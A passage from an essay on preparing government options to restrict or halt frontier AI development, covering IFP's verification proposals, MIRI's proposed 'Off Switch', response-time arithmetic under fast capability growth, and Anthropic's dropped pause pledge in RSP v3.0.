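- Governments will inevitably have to provide some oversight of such a powerful technology with both civilian and military uses.
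- Building the institutions to do this will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The last assumption is the main reason to start now. Governments need time to hire scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft powers that are flexible but lawful. If they wait until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Someone who thinks transformative AI is 30 years away could accept the other three assumptions and still see no hurry.

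Winter and Bullock recommend reporting rules, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing, better security for model weights and a reserve corps of outside experts. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify this spending many times over. This is a good argument for larger budgets, but it doesn't help governments prioritize preparations that need the same few experts. In the launch-or-hold example, raising the chance of stopping a dangerous launch from zero to 25% adds 15 to the value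 of launching. A government that was going to launch anyway should therefore spend up to 15 on preparations that achieve this, and nothing on those that leave the chance unchanged.

IFP uses five criteria to choose its 23 recommendations. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or clearly useful even if the risks prove small. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. One recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. It meets the criteria fairly easily, because the government would need people who understand AI even if research automation stalled. IFP doesn't argue that automation justifies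 a restriction today.

#### Checking what other countries do

Much of IFP's plan concerns verification, or checking how others use their chips. Devices in a data centre could measure power use to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Automated spot checks could rerun a small sample of the calculations. A trusted AI system could inspect sensitive files, report only whether anyone had broken an agreement, and then erase its memory.

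None of these methods is mature. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to build test hardware and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Teams could also compete under mock agreements, with prizes for breaking the rules without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken them.

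Better verification could make a restriction narrower and easier to end. Governments would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns to make an international agreement reliable today. With good verification, they could limit only the most dangerous uses of chips and leave the rest of the industry running, so they would have less to rebuild when the restriction ended.

IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The two countries would also discuss which verification methods they might use and whether they or a third party should do the checking. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same questions. None of this would commit anyone to a restriction, but it could shorten later negotiations.

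IFP would also tighten export controls and make it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models. In its best case, these measures would extend the US lead from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to hold, but China may be less willing to cooperate on verification with a country that is trying to widen the gap.

### The "off switch"

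The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also wants to create an option before there is agreement to use it. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch" that could halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. MIRI believes the world should eventually use this switch, whereas Winter and Bullock hope and even expect that governments will never need a dramatic response at short notice.

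A government might need only auditors and a court order to stop one company's training for a month. MIRI's halt could last for decades, so governments would have to find and monitor the relevant chips in many countries, including smaller groups of chips as algorithms improved and perhaps eventually consumer hardware. MIRI's research agenda leaves many details open, including who should control the switch, how a version covering only the United States would work, and how widely powerful models could spread before a halt became impossible.

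The halt would end once researchers had justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophic risk. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that researchers don't yet know all the technical problems they would have to solve. Governments therefore can't write a precise condition for resuming. People who fear a permanent restriction have more reason to object to this halt than to a three-month pause with a fixed end, even though MIRI doesn't intend it to be permanent.

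### When the option is worthless

An option to restrict AI is useful only if officials recognise the danger in time, are willing to act, and can act fast enough. Suppose they have an 80% chance of recognising the danger in time, a 50% chance of acting if they recognise it, and a 60% chance of being fast enough if they act. The chance of stopping a dangerous launch is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%. Making the response fast enough every time would raise this only to 40%, because officials might still miss the danger or refuse to act.

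Suppose that a measure of AI capability doubles every four months. If a government takes six months to respond, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. The four-month doubling time is an assumption. IFP gives a long-run doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a doubling time of roughly five months for hacking ability.

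| Time taken to respond | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 28 times | 11 times |

As systems advance to 2.8 times their starting level, the danger they pose may barely change, or it may appear suddenly at some level in between, rather than grow in proportion.

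If the government knows the dangerous level, a four-month doubling time and a six-month response mean that it should start responding when systems reach about 35% of that level. If automation had already cut the doubling time to two months, the government would have to start at about 12%. Starting so early leads to more false alarms, and each one could make officials less willing to act on the next alarm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that false alarms could be costly but that pressing the switch too late would be disastrous.

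Preparation can help a government respond sooner. If it has already chosen auditors and agreed on their access to companies, it might act in three months instead of six and face systems 1.7 times further along. But preparation won't help much if most of the delay comes from disagreement about whether the danger is real.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can drop its own commitment to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped the pledge when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

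The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

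Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the change, which doesn't mention the pause pledge, explains why the thresholds had disappointed the company. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case, and US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

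Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses' crew could keep him tied up because they could not hear the Sirens, but Anthropic could drop its own promise when keeping it looked too burdensome. A restriction is more reliable if the people who can lift it don't benefit from doing so.

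The new policy also moved the threshold for AI research automation to a later stage, and Anthropic now promises less when a model reaches it. Previously, Anthropic had promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund report that the threshold is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The policy now only recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that the risks are under control.

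thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Williams and Freund are more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they note that it kept its existing safeguards, and they welcome its promise to publish risk reports every three to six months. But they also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk would not have the same effect.

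Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May. No legislature could revise a law that often, and frequent revision is useful when models change quickly. But rivals and governments can't rely on a promise that the company can rewrite every month. Anthropic's later pauses show that it will sometimes stop work without having pledged to, though it decides for itself when to start again.

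### Two objections to preparing first

People who want a restriction now may worry that preparation gives governments an excuse to postpone it. The AI Futures Project warns that if a government plans to wait until AI fully automates software engineering, it may never act. The government could change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until it had already passed more dangerous ones. The group therefore wants to test modest restrictions immediately, such as a rule that 5 to 20% of computing power must go to safety research. This would give regulators experience and set a precedent that makes later restrictions easier.

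Winter and Bullock reply that people who favour stricter measures should support preparation anyway, because proposals such as a treaty banning frontier development have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This argument applies to someone who wants a worldwide ban, but not to someone who could get the safety rule adopted this year. A preparation plan would be harder to use as an excuse for delay if it named the evidence that would trigger a restriction and the official who would have to respond.

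Preparation could also make officials overconfident. If they believe they have a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous launch, launching appears to be worth 82 in the launch-or-hold example, slightly more than the 80 from holding with no risk of losing the option. If the true chance is 24%, launching is worth only about 54. Preparation should therefore include realistic drills.

The opposite objection is that preparation makes later restrictions too easy. Winter and Bullock consider the worry that regulators with new tools will imagine problems that call for them. They reply that most of their proposals give governments information and expertise instead of new powers to restrict companies, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. As a warning, they cite the US Department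 of War's dispute with Anthropic, where the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

This reply is less convincing for MIRI's off switch, which would be a very substantial power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends, and suggests reducing that risk through a multilateral treaty that applies the same rules to every country.

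Governments may also restrict AI when they are unprepared. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres and that 14 states are considering moratoriums. A ban on data centres limits safe uses of AI along with dangerous ones, so a government that could identify and stop only the dangerous work would have less reason to impose such a ban.

The objection is strongest when preparation makes a restriction easier to start but not easier to end. A government could address this by requiring the auditors who can recommend a halt to also report when a company has met the conditions for resuming.
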